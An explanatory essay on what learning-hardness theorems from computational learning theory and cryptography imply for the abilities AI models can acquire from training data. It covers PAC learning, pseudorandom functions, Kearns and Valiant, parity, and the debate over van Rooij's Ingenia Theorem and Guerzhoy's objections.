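# What learning-hardness theorems imply about the capabilities AI models can acquire from training data

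## What a learning-hardness theorem proves

A learning-hardness theorem is a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn a given family of functions from examples, if a stated assumption is true. The assumption usually comes from cryptography, the study of how to keep information from an observer with limited computing power. A cipher is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an eavesdropper tries to work out the rule from a collection of inputs and their outputs. The cipher is good if this fails. Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, called machine learning and cryptanalysis (the search for attacks on cryptographic schemes) "sister fields" because the secret key that a codebreaker seeks corresponds to the unknown function that a learning algorithm seeks.

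Learning-hardness theorems matter for AI because large AI models acquire most of their abilities through training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. If there are rules that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, there may be abilities that no amount of such training will produce. Whether this follows depends on what the theorems prove and which learners, data and rules they cover.

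### Efficient learning from examples

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced the first definition of learning that gave as much weight to computing time as to the amount of data. Its modern form is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the model as follows.

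The inputs are all strings of n bits, and each function in a fixed family labels every input 0 or 1. The learner knows the family but not which member f is the target. It receives random inputs x from some probability distribution D, each with its correct label f(x), and must then output a hypothesis h, a program for predicting labels. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input from D. An algorithm PAC-learns the family if, for every target f, every distribution D and every choice of small numbers ε and δ, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because the sample may be unrepresentative, and an error of ε because rare inputs may never appear in the sample.

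"Efficient" means that the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. At n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. The hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise the learning algorithm could put off all the work until prediction time.

Three variants of the learning problem matter later. The first fixes the input distribution, usually to the uniform one, in which all n-bit strings are equally likely. The second lets the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels, which is called making membership queries. The third requires only weak learning, where the hypothesis need only beat a coin toss by a margin of 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. A hardness theorem is stronger if it holds even when the learner gets more help or has an easier target.

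A shortage of data is not what makes these problems hard. Suppose the family has N members and the learner simply tries them all until one fits every example. A wrong candidate with error above ε survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Add this up over all N candidates and the chance that any bad one survives is below N·e^(−εm), so

m = (1/ε)(ln N + ln 1/δ)

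examples are enough. The logarithm does the work here. Suppose a 128-bit key picks the target, so that N = 2¹²⁸. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, about 9,300 examples suffice. The trouble is the search. At a billion billion keys per second, going through all of them would take some ten trillion years. As Servedio points out, the same bound covers even the family of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates): polynomially many examples determine a good answer, and the open question is whether any algorithm can find it in reasonable time.

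Representing a function is different from learning it. A network represents a function if some setting of its parameters computes it. Learning requires a procedure that reaches such a setting, or an equally good one, from the data. For all the families below, a small circuit with the secret written into it computes the target perfectly, so the theorems do not show that neural networks are too small or too simple for these rules.

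### One-way functions, pseudorandom functions and keys

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on average. Given only y = F(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that F maps to y, except with negligible probability, meaning a probability that falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the length of x. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes. Computing the product takes microseconds, but nobody has published a fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and confidence in any particular candidate can fall. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) lists private-key encryption, commitment schemes and pseudorandom functions among the tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do.

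A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each value of a secret key s. Anyone who holds s can compute f_s(x) quickly for any x. Without s, no efficient algorithm can tell f_s from a truly random function, in which an independent coin toss fixed the output for every input, even if the algorithm can look up outputs for inputs it chooses. This claim looks bold because the keyed functions are a tiny fraction of all functions. With n-bit keys and inputs, there are only 2ⁿ keyed functions, out of 2^(2ⁿ) functions in all. For n = 10, that is 1,024 out of about 10³⁰⁸.

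In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build families of pseudorandom functions from simpler pseudorandom generators, and later work showed that any one-way function suffices. Rivest notes that their paper drew an analogy with learning physics from experiments. If a universe had pseudorandom laws, they would be easy to compute but infeasible to learn by experiment.

Valiant saw the consequence for learning at once. If a cipher withstands an attacker who may choose messages and see their encryptions, then no efficient procedure can deduce even an approximation to the encrypting function from its values. That is just what it means for the function to be unlearnable, so "some easy-to-compute functions are not learnable" if good ciphers exist. (He added that teachers would then have to build complicated concepts up out of simple ones.)

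### Why nobody can learn a pseudorandom function

The proof is short. It turns any supposed learner into a device that breaks the cryptography.

Suppose that some efficient learner L works for a pseudorandom family on uniformly random inputs. It need not work well. Say that its hypothesis is right on 1/2 + γ of all inputs, averaged over the choice of key and over the luck of the sample, where γ is small but not negligible; 1 per cent will do for illustration. (A learner in the PAC sense may fail altogether with probability δ. Setting δ to γ/2 takes care of this and costs at most half of the advantage.)

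Now imagine a sealed box that holds an unknown function g. Either g is f_s for a random key s, or g is a truly random function, and the task is to tell which. Proceed like this:

1. Draw m random inputs, look up g on each of them, and pass the labelled examples to L.
2. Collect the hypothesis h that L outputs.
3. Draw one fresh input x*, different from all inputs looked up so far, and compute the prediction h(x*).
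4. Look up g(x*). If the prediction is right, answer "pseudorandom". If it is wrong, answer "random".

If the box holds f_s, the learner has received exactly the kind of data it works on, so its prediction is right with probability about 0.51. The fresh input must differ from those already used, which lowers this probability by at most m/2ⁿ. For a trillion examples and n = 128, that is around 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

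If the box holds a truly random function, g(x*) is a fair coin toss, independent of every value looked up before. The hypothesis was complete before g(x*) was looked up, so its prediction is right with probability exactly one half. This is true however ingenious L is and however many examples it has received, because the examples contain no information about g(x*).

The procedure therefore answers "pseudorandom" 51 per cent of the time when the function is pseudorandom and 50 per cent of the time when it is truly random. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules out a gap of that size. Servedio's version of the argument estimates the accuracy of h on several fresh inputs instead of testing it on one. With 100,000 inputs, a threshold at 50.5 per cent gives the wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time. In either version, an efficient learner for the family would be an efficient attack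 on it, so if the family is pseudorandom, no such learner exists.

The argument applies to any L that runs in polynomial time, including gradient descent on a network of any architecture and methods nobody has thought of yet. It still applies if L chooses its own inputs, since whoever holds the box can look those up too. A larger dataset doesn't help unless it is so large that reading it takes more than polynomial time. The conclusion also rules out partial success, so L cannot find a hypothesis with 60 per cent accuracy that further training might improve.

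The theorem has two limits. First, it concerns a randomly chosen member of a family, and it rules out a single learner that works for most keys. It doesn't show that f_s is hard to learn for any one fixed key s, because a program that ignores all data and outputs f_s "learns" f_s perfectly. Second, the theorem rests on an assumption, and Servedio explains why some assumption is unavoidable at present. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then an efficient algorithm could find a circuit of suitable size that fits any given data, and every family of polynomial-size circuits would be learnable. A proof of hardness with no assumption would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

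### Kearns and Valiant: hardness for simple formulae

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved hardness for classes much weaker than general circuits. One of these is Boolean formulae, which are expressions built from AND, OR and NOT that may use each intermediate result only once. These results leave much less reason to suspect that only contrived circuits are hard to learn.

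Kearns and Valiant's theorem is independent of representation, unlike some earlier hardness results. For example, Pitt and Valiant had shown that rules of the form "all of these conditions hold, or all of those do" are NP-hard to learn if the learner must write its hypothesis in that same form. The problem becomes easy if the learner can write an AND of two-way ORs instead. A hardness result that depends on the form of the hypothesis shows something about a notation and rather little about learning. Kearns and Valiant allowed any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, which includes any neural network of reasonable size.

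The argument uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can pick a message x, encrypt it with the public key to get y, and record the pair (y, x). Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function, and she can make as many as she likes. If she had an efficient algorithm for learning the function from these examples, she could use it to produce a program that decrypts other people's messages.

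In the RSA cipher, the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Encryption turns x into x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Raising the result to a secret exponent d, again mod N, gives x back. Kearns and Valiant used the last bit of x, which shows whether x is odd, as the label to learn. Alexi and colleagues had already proved that anyone who can guess this bit with accuracy 1/2 + 1/p, for some polynomial p, can recover all of x, so even weak learning would break RSA.

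The remaining problem was that raising a number to a large power seems to need a deep circuit, and a formula is shallow. They got around this by putting part of the computation into the input. Each example contains y and its successive squares y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. Eve could have computed these herself, so they give her no new information. But someone who knows d now only has to pick the right entries from the list and multiply them.

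In a toy case, let p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, and let e = 3, for which d = 27. The message 7 encrypts to 7³ = 343, which is 13 mod 55. The example lists 13 and its repeated squares mod 55: 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the holder of d multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth entries, 13 · 4 · 36 · 31, and gets 7 mod 55. The label is 1 because 7 is odd. Anyone can factor 55, but with primes of a thousand bits, finding out which entries to multiply is as hard as breaking the cipher, even though the rule "multiply these particular entries and report the last bit" is still a small formula.

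Using this construction and two similar ones, Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient weak learner for polynomial-size Boolean formulae could be used to invert RSA, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4), and recognise quadratic residues (perfect squares modulo N). Cryptographers believe all three tasks are infeasible. The same result holds for finite automata, which are machines that read a string once with a fixed number of internal states, and for threshold circuits of constant depth. Threshold circuits are the closest of these to neural networks, because a threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much as an artificial neuron does.

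Later results applied to functions even closer to small neural networks. Servedio reports Naor and Reingold's theorem that circuits of majority gates only five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring Blum integers is hard. Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn if a certain lattice problem is hard. A halfspace tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, so an intersection of halfspaces is a network with one hidden layer of threshold units and a single AND at the output.

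This simplicity comes with a more limited claim about the data. The pseudorandom-function theorem holds on uniformly random inputs. Kearns and Valiant's theorem belongs to the distribution-free model, in which a learner must cope with any distribution, and their proof uses a distribution that gives weight only to inputs with a correct list of squares. The theorem therefore does not show that formulae are hard to learn on more ordinary inputs.

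### The converse: what follows if there are no one-way functions

One-way functions are enough to make some families unlearnable. They are also necessary, if one is careful about the kind of learning.

The idea goes back to Impagliazzo and Levin, who suggested in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, a single method, "universal extrapolation", could predict any efficiently generated data. Their paper did not specify the algorithm, according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved a precise version for an average-case form of PAC learning, assuming that the target function is chosen independently of the input distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this assumption and also allowed noisy or partly unpredictable labels.

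Their theorem assumes that no infinitely-often one-way function exists, meaning no function that is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, even if not at all of them. It also assumes that one efficient program chooses a secret string of s bits, and that another uses this secret to generate the labelled examples independently of one another. The learner need not know either program. Under these assumptions, there is an efficient learner that, on average over the choice of secret, comes within ε of the accuracy of the best possible predictor, using on the order of s/ε² examples. This result covers only data generated in this way, so it does not show that everything is learnable without cryptography. Conversely, if such a learner exists, there are no infinitely-often one-way functions.

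The prediction method roughly amounts to running a universal computer backwards. The computer takes a random string as its program and prints some data within a time limit, so the data are easy to compute from the program. If no easily computed function is hard to invert, an algorithm can take the data so far and sample a random program that would have printed them. It then lets that program continue and uses the next output as its prediction. Like a scientist, the algorithm favours simple explanations. It works only "on average" because the inversion works only on average.

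The restriction to efficiently generated data is essential. For arbitrary target functions in the worst case, the task is provably impossible because there are functions that no efficient program can approximate to any useful degree. The theorem is also compatible with NP problems being hard. Complexity theorists call a world with hard-on-average NP problems but no one-way functions "Pessiland", and they have not been able to rule out that we live in it. In 2026, Hirahara and Nanashima tightened the connection by showing that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that predicts the labels.

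The converse is perhaps more informative about where unlearnable data might come from. If an efficient process produces data on which every efficient learner fails on average, then one-way functions exist, and these provide the means to do cryptography. Complexity alone is therefore not enough to make data this hard to learn.

### Parity, and hardness for gradient methods only

Neural networks trained in the usual way fail to learn some functions that other methods learn easily. The simplest example is parity. Each parity function is defined by a secret set S of positions in an n-bit string, which plays the role of the key. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

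For the calculation it helps to write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity for S is then the product of the x_i with i in S; call it χ_S(x). Take two different sets S and T and multiply their parities. Every position that lies in both contributes x_i² = 1 and drops out, so that the product is itself a parity, over the positions that lie in exactly one of the two sets. There is at least one such position. On uniformly random inputs its value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest, and hence the product averages to zero:

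E[χ_S(x) · χ_T(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ T.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a partly correct guess at the secret predicts the labels no better than a coin flip. If the secret has ten positions, a guess with nine right and one wrong does no better than a guess with all ten wrong.

Gradient descent depends on getting warmer. At each step it computes how the average error over the data would change if each parameter moved a little, and it moves all of them in the direction that reduces the error. Let h be the network's output, and let g be the rate at which h changes with one particular parameter. With half the squared error as the measure of loss, the gradient for that parameter is

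E[h(x) · g(x)] − E[χ_S(x) · g(x)].

Only the second term of the gradient, the correlation between g and the true parity, depends on the secret S. Since the different parities are uncorrelated and each has average square 1, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g² (this is Parseval's identity from Fourier analysis). Averaged over M candidate secrets, the squared correlation is therefore at most the average of g² divided by M.

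For 10 secret positions among 100 there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret then has a typical size of about one part in four million, compared with g itself. An average over B examples carries random noise of about one part in √B. For the signal to stand out of the noise in a single step, B would have to be of the order of M, or more than ten trillion examples. With a smaller sample the first step is practically the same whatever the secret is. The second step starts from practically the same place, and so on. (The bound is an average over candidates, and a network whose design happens to favour certain sets can do better on those.)

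Gradient-specific hardness is hardness for methods that see the data only through averages. The standard formal version is Kearns's statistical query model, in which a learner never receives individual examples and can only request the approximate average of some quantity over the distribution. Servedio reports that Kearns proved parity unlearnable in this model, and that such proofs need no unproven assumption. The proofs concern information that never reaches the learner, so they hold whatever its computing power. Gradient descent roughly fits the model. Each step uses an average over a finite batch, but if the batch is very small and the average is computed to high precision, it can reveal more about individual examples than the model permits.

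An algorithm that may look at the examples one by one has no difficulty. Go back to bits 0 and 1, and let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to the secret and 0 if it does not. Each example is then an equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (mod 2),

with known x and y and a hundred unknown bits s_i. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving linear equations by subtracting one from another, works here as it does for ordinary numbers. It needs 100 equations that are independent of each other. The first 100 random examples provide them only about 29 per cent of the time, but with 110 the chance of falling short is below one in a thousand. The computation takes on the order of a million bit operations, a fraction of a second on any laptop, and it makes no use of the fact that the secret has only ten positions.

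So parity on noiseless data is efficiently PAC-learnable, and a proof that gradient methods fail on it applies only to those methods. No efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function, because the sealed-box argument applies to Gaussian elimination and every other efficient algorithm.

Noise brings the two kinds of hardness closer together. If each label is wrong with some fixed probability, elimination fails, because one false equation spoils the result and the method cannot tell which one it was. With 1,000 unknown bits and 5 per cent of labels wrong, the probability that a set of 1,000 equations contains no errors is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The best general algorithm that Servedio cites for noisy parity, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly faster than exhaustive search over all subsets. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm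 exists.

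## From a theorem to a claim about capabilities

Learning-hardness theorems concern families of functions and the algorithms for learning them from examples. Forecasts about AI concern whether a language model (a neural network that learns to continue text) will acquire a specific ability, given more data and computing power. An argument from a theorem to the conclusion that the model will not acquire the ability needs five premises.

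1. The capability is a random member of a large family of functions, and the learner lacks the key that picks it out.
2. The training data show only inputs and final answers.
3. The choice of training inputs does not depend on the key.
4. The learner's computing power is below the cost of an attack at the key size actually in use.
5. The cryptographic assumption is true.

The proof for pseudorandom functions shows why each premise is needed. Without premise 1, the learner may already contain the rule. Premise 2 matters because the proof lets the learner see only the function's values, whereas written-out intermediate steps could expose the key a piece at a time. Premise 3 excludes a helpful teacher. The proof still works if the learner picks its own inputs, but a teacher who knows a 128-bit key can choose 128 inputs whose first bits together give the key. Premise 4 is needed to apply a statement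 about growth rates to a real machine, because a 20-bit key has only about a million possible values and a laptop can try them all. Premise 5 is needed because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

If all five premises hold, the model will fail. If any of them is false, the model may still fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Why the theorems never cover one known function

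SHA-256 is a fixed, public hash function that turns a message of almost any length into 256 bits that look random. A learning algorithm could ignore its training data and simply output a program for SHA-256. This algorithm is fast, and its program makes no errors on any distribution of inputs, so it meets the definition of a PAC learner. SHA-256 is therefore learnable, whatever cryptographic assumptions we make. The same argument applies to any efficient function that somebody can write down.

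The designer has put the answer into the algorithm, which looks like cheating, but developers of language models do much the same thing when they train on text that includes the SHA-256 standard and programs that implement it. Building in the answer doesn't work for a keyed family, because the designer has to commit to an answer before anyone draws the key. If keys have 128 bits, an algorithm that stores a trillion keys contains the right one with probability 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

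The claim that for every learner there is some function it fails to learn is weaker than the claim that there is a single function every learner fails to learn. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia interpret the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about learning with no assumptions on the target, as the weaker claim that every algorithm fails on at least one distribution. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, gives a similar warning about the PAC model. Even if small circuits are hard to learn in that model, each learner may fail on a different function and distribution, and "a single hard-to-learn function and distribution might not exist".

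*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats a model's parameters, which number about a trillion in frontier models, as what complexity theorists call advice, meaning extra information that an algorithm has from the start and does not have to compute. The paper uses a definition of pseudorandomness that already allows the attacker any polynomial amount of advice. A proof that starts from this definition therefore covers a pretrained model as well as an untrained one, provided that the key is independent of everything the model has seen. The assumption that the learner lacks the key must then hold for its parameters, its training text and its prompt.

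Hidden parameters do not suffice for premise 1 either. Suppose a bank approves a loan when a weighted sum of a hundred facts about the applicant passes a threshold, and it keeps the weights secret. The family of possible rules is enormous, and an outsider doesn't know the weights. Yet linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, can find weights that fit the bank's past decisions, and with enough examples these weights predict most of its future ones. Weights that are nearly right usually give the right answer, whereas a guess at a parity is useless if it gets one position wrong. Premise 1 requires a proof that the particular family is hard to learn, and for most families with unknown parameters nobody has proved this.

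The clearest cases that satisfy premise 1 are tasks that cryptographers designed to be too hard for outsiders, such as reading messages encrypted with someone else's cipher. For any other task, we have to examine the task itself to determine whether it satisfies the premise before a theorem becomes relevant.

### Four tasks that look alike

Cryptographic tasks all involve strings that look like noise, and a model may fail at any of them, but the reasons can differ. The obstacle is representation if no network of the given size and shape computes the function. It is computation if no feasible procedure does the task, even with a complete description of it. It is inference from data if an efficient rule exists but the learner cannot work out which rule it is.

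| Task | Where the obstacle lies | Does a learning-hardness theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a public hash | Representation, if the model must answer in a single pass; none of the three if it can write out steps or run code | No |
| Find a message with a given hash | Computation | No; the difficulty is that of inverting a known function |
| Decrypt a message with the key in the prompt | Representation, again only for a single pass | No |
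| Predict a keyed rule from examples | Inference from data | Yes |

SHA-256 processes each block of a message in 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. Fortnow puts the depth of frontier models at about a hundred layers, so a single pass may well be too shallow to compute the hash. A model can overcome this limit by writing down intermediate results. Fortnow's argument uses the Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. A circuit of constant depth can compute the machine's next state from its current one, so a network that writes down each state and reads it back can carry out any polynomial-time computation. A model can also write a program and run it, as models do to multiply large numbers.

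(A network whose only training consisted of messages and their hashes would almost certainly not discover SHA-256. That is a sensible prediction about training, but no theorem supports it, because there is only one SHA-256.)

Inverting the hash is hard for a different reason. The function is fully known, and training data is easy to generate by hashing random messages and recording each hash as the input and its message as the answer. For any one-way function f, Fortnow uses such pairs, (f(x), x), as an example of a distribution that is easy to sample yet infeasible to compute with. A small circuit that could compute the second half of the pair from the first would invert f. So if the hash is one-way in this sense, training fails because inversion is too hard to compute for any feasible network to represent it.

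In RSA, decryption is also the inverse of a public function, but a secret exponent makes the inverse easy to compute. A small circuit that decrypts therefore exists, and an outsider has to find out which one it is. This is why Kearns and Valiant could use RSA to prove a theorem about learning simple formulae. A hash without such a secret would not have worked, because its inverse is not a simple function.

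If a model has both the encrypted message and the key in its prompt, it doesn't have to infer anything, and decrypting the message is computationally feasible. With a 128-bit key, the widely used AES cipher takes ten rounds, so a model that fails has failed to carry out a long calculation correctly or to write code that does.

The theorems cover only one of the four tasks, the one in which the learner gets examples of inputs and outputs instead of the key. A 128-bit key has few enough possible values that about 9,300 examples determine a good answer. The data therefore contain the information the learner needs, but the learner cannot extract it.

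Fortnow also proves what the best model of such data looks like. Let a pseudorandom generator turn a random seed of 128 bits into a string of 1,000 bits, let D be the distribution of its outputs, and let U be the uniform distribution, in which all strings of that length are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of extra bits that it costs to encode strings from D with a code designed for some other distribution μ. For the uniform distribution it is 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits, which means that almost all of the string is in principle predictable. Now let μ be any efficiently computable model that fits the data at least as well as the uniform distribution:

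KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U).

Then KL(U‖μ) is negligible. (The theorem requires μ to give every string at least some exponentially small probability, as language models typically do.) A model that fits these data as well as it efficiently can will therefore learn none of their structure and give each value of the next bit a probability close to 1/2.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument of this type in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, and it doesn't involve ciphers. They claim to have proved that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a system with human-like or human-level cognition. They were arguing against the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intelligence, is inevitable and near. They also wanted to stop cognitive scientists from treating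 trained models as models of the mind.

Their proof begins with a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample repeatedly from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and s has length n. The data contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can store a program of up to K bits. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is computation, so some program generates human behaviour.

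For each situation s, let B_s be the set of human-like behaviours and B the set of all possible ones. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance level: if 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Ingenia has to do only slightly better, and only with probability δ(n) over the random draw of the sample. Both ε and δ can be very small as long as they are not negligible.

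Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method solves this problem, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose intractability they take from a 2022 paper by Hirahara. An instance consists of a number k and a source of examples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds. In the first, some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x without error. In the second, no program of at most k bits, however slow, does better than a coin toss by more than a tiny margin. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient (possibly randomised) algorithms for all NP problems.

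Suppose now that Ingenia has an efficient method M for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set the memory limit K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the source and collect the program A that it outputs.
3. Measure the accuracy of A on fresh samples.
4. Repeat many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If this program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

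If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a non-negligible probability of finding a useful one. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is below 1 in 20,000. If no program of that length beats a coin toss, no output of M can pass the test. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, which no efficient procedure can do if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The reasoning resembles the sealed-box proof, with an NP-hard problem in place of the cipher.

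Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", or even like one coherent capacity of that mind, such as language, reasoning, problem-solving or perception. They say such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve, and are at best "decoys". They also argue that building the mind part by part would not avoid the problem, because a tractable way to make the parts and join them up would be a tractable way to make the whole.

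In the Dutch trade magazine Computable, van Rooij called creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". A talk report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language and literature studies, states the theorem more carefully, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that D stands for two different distributions. In the story about Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 requires a method that works on human behaviour to work on the second distribution too, which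 isn't guaranteed.

Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the original paper defines AI-by-Learning so that M must handle every such distribution, and he accepts that the proof can then work. But the problem is then to learn an arbitrary function from examples. Its hardness shows that some functions are unlearnable, which Valiant had already pointed out in 1984.

He also argues by reductio, replacing "AGI" throughout the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. No step of the proof depends on how broad the task is, so a defender could not save it by answering that ImageNet is a narrow test and human perception is broad.

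The objection seems decisive against the headline claim. In terms of premise 1, human behaviour is one distribution, not one drawn at random from a large family after the engineer has chosen a method. Engineers can study it while designing the method and discard whatever works badly on it.

A repaired proof would have to start from the human distribution, and Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can write such a proof soon. It would require a mathematical definition of that distribution, and nobody has one. Calling human behaviour "almost" arbitrary would not be enough, because it is full of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to prefer some kinds of rule to others. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, do well on photographs because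 they have a suitable bias. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find a bias that suits AGI, but a proof would have to show that none exists.

The more interesting repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. If so, some human behaviour might consist of the inputs and outputs of a function that no efficient method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people who use pen and paper leave intermediate steps behind, and that learning may become easier if the data include them. Without those steps, the problem becomes artificial. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad (a random key as long as the message and used only once), nobody can predict what they will write, but this is not an interesting limit on AI. Guerzhoy also doubts that people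 execute arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known algorithms or ones similar to them, and the training data may contain code for those.

A person carrying out a keyed computation either reads the key from something in the situation, such as a sheet of instructions, or has memorised it. In the first case, a model in the same situation also has the key and only needs to compute. If the person memorised the key in private, the model cannot predict the output, but neither can another person, so this failure does not make the model any less human-like.

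Even a sound proof would limit how humanlike an AI system's behavior can be, which is different from how capable it can be. The set B_s contains what people might do, so a chess program that plays moves too strong for any human would count as a failure.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

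### Which kind of limit a sceptic has in mind

In a later paper, Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they invoke:

- Uncomputability: no computer can produce language at a human level. Some people argue this from Gödel's incompleteness theorems.
- Intractability: a computer could do it in principle, but not in a feasible time. Guerzhoy places here Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the problem of working out which beliefs a new fact leaves untouched.
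- Unlearnability: an efficient program exists, but models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues belongs here.
- Insufficient capacity: the models cannot represent the required function. The "stochastic parrots" comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, is an example.
- Category error: human language is not a computational process in the first place.

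He also separates definite claims of uncomputability or intractability from claims that something "may be" so, because only the definite ones require a proof.

Guerzhoy applied the scheme to well-known arguments and found that a surprising number were about learnability. LeCun, for example, holds that language models lack world models (internal models of how the world works). A large enough network can represent a world model, so the dispute must be about whether training on text produces one. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3 soon did. No learning-hardness theorem supported their claim, since addition is one known function.

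The unlearnability category combines two problems that the theorems treat separately. A learner may have too few examples, or it may have enough but be unable to process them in time. More data can fix only the first problem. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and colleagues as implicitly claiming that models need exponentially many examples, but their reduction doesn't support that claim. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so by the counting bound a number of examples roughly proportional to k is enough to identify a good one, although the search for it is infeasible.

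Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics who believe that the mind is physical are entitled to assume that P differs from NP. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He prefers to doubt that P differs from NP. The argument works against claims that no feasible process can create a human-level mind. It has less force against claims about learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution did not work from a set of situations and responses.

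### Why NP-hardness is a poor foundation

Even if an argument from NP-hardness met all of Guerzhoy's demands, it would face a difficulty that an argument from cryptography avoids, because NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P differs from NP, any efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem must fail on some instances, but these may be rare. The satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve instances with a million variables. Premise 1 concerns a randomly chosen key, so it requires a typical member of the family to be hard to learn.

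The Ingenia Theorem has a related weakness in its memory limit K. In the "chance" case, no program of at most k bits predicts the labels, but a longer one might. A method that could write longer programs might therefore score well in both cases, and step 5 would no longer distinguish them. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that Ingenia can buy more memory to raise the limit, as the makers of large models do all the time. The higher limit creates a new problem with its own hard distributions, but a distribution that was hard at the old limit may not be hard at the new one.

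In 2008, Applebaum and colleagues examined whether "P differs from NP" implies that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn even when the learner may output any efficient hypothesis. They found that the usual methods are unlikely to prove that it does. The existence of one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption, does imply this hardness.

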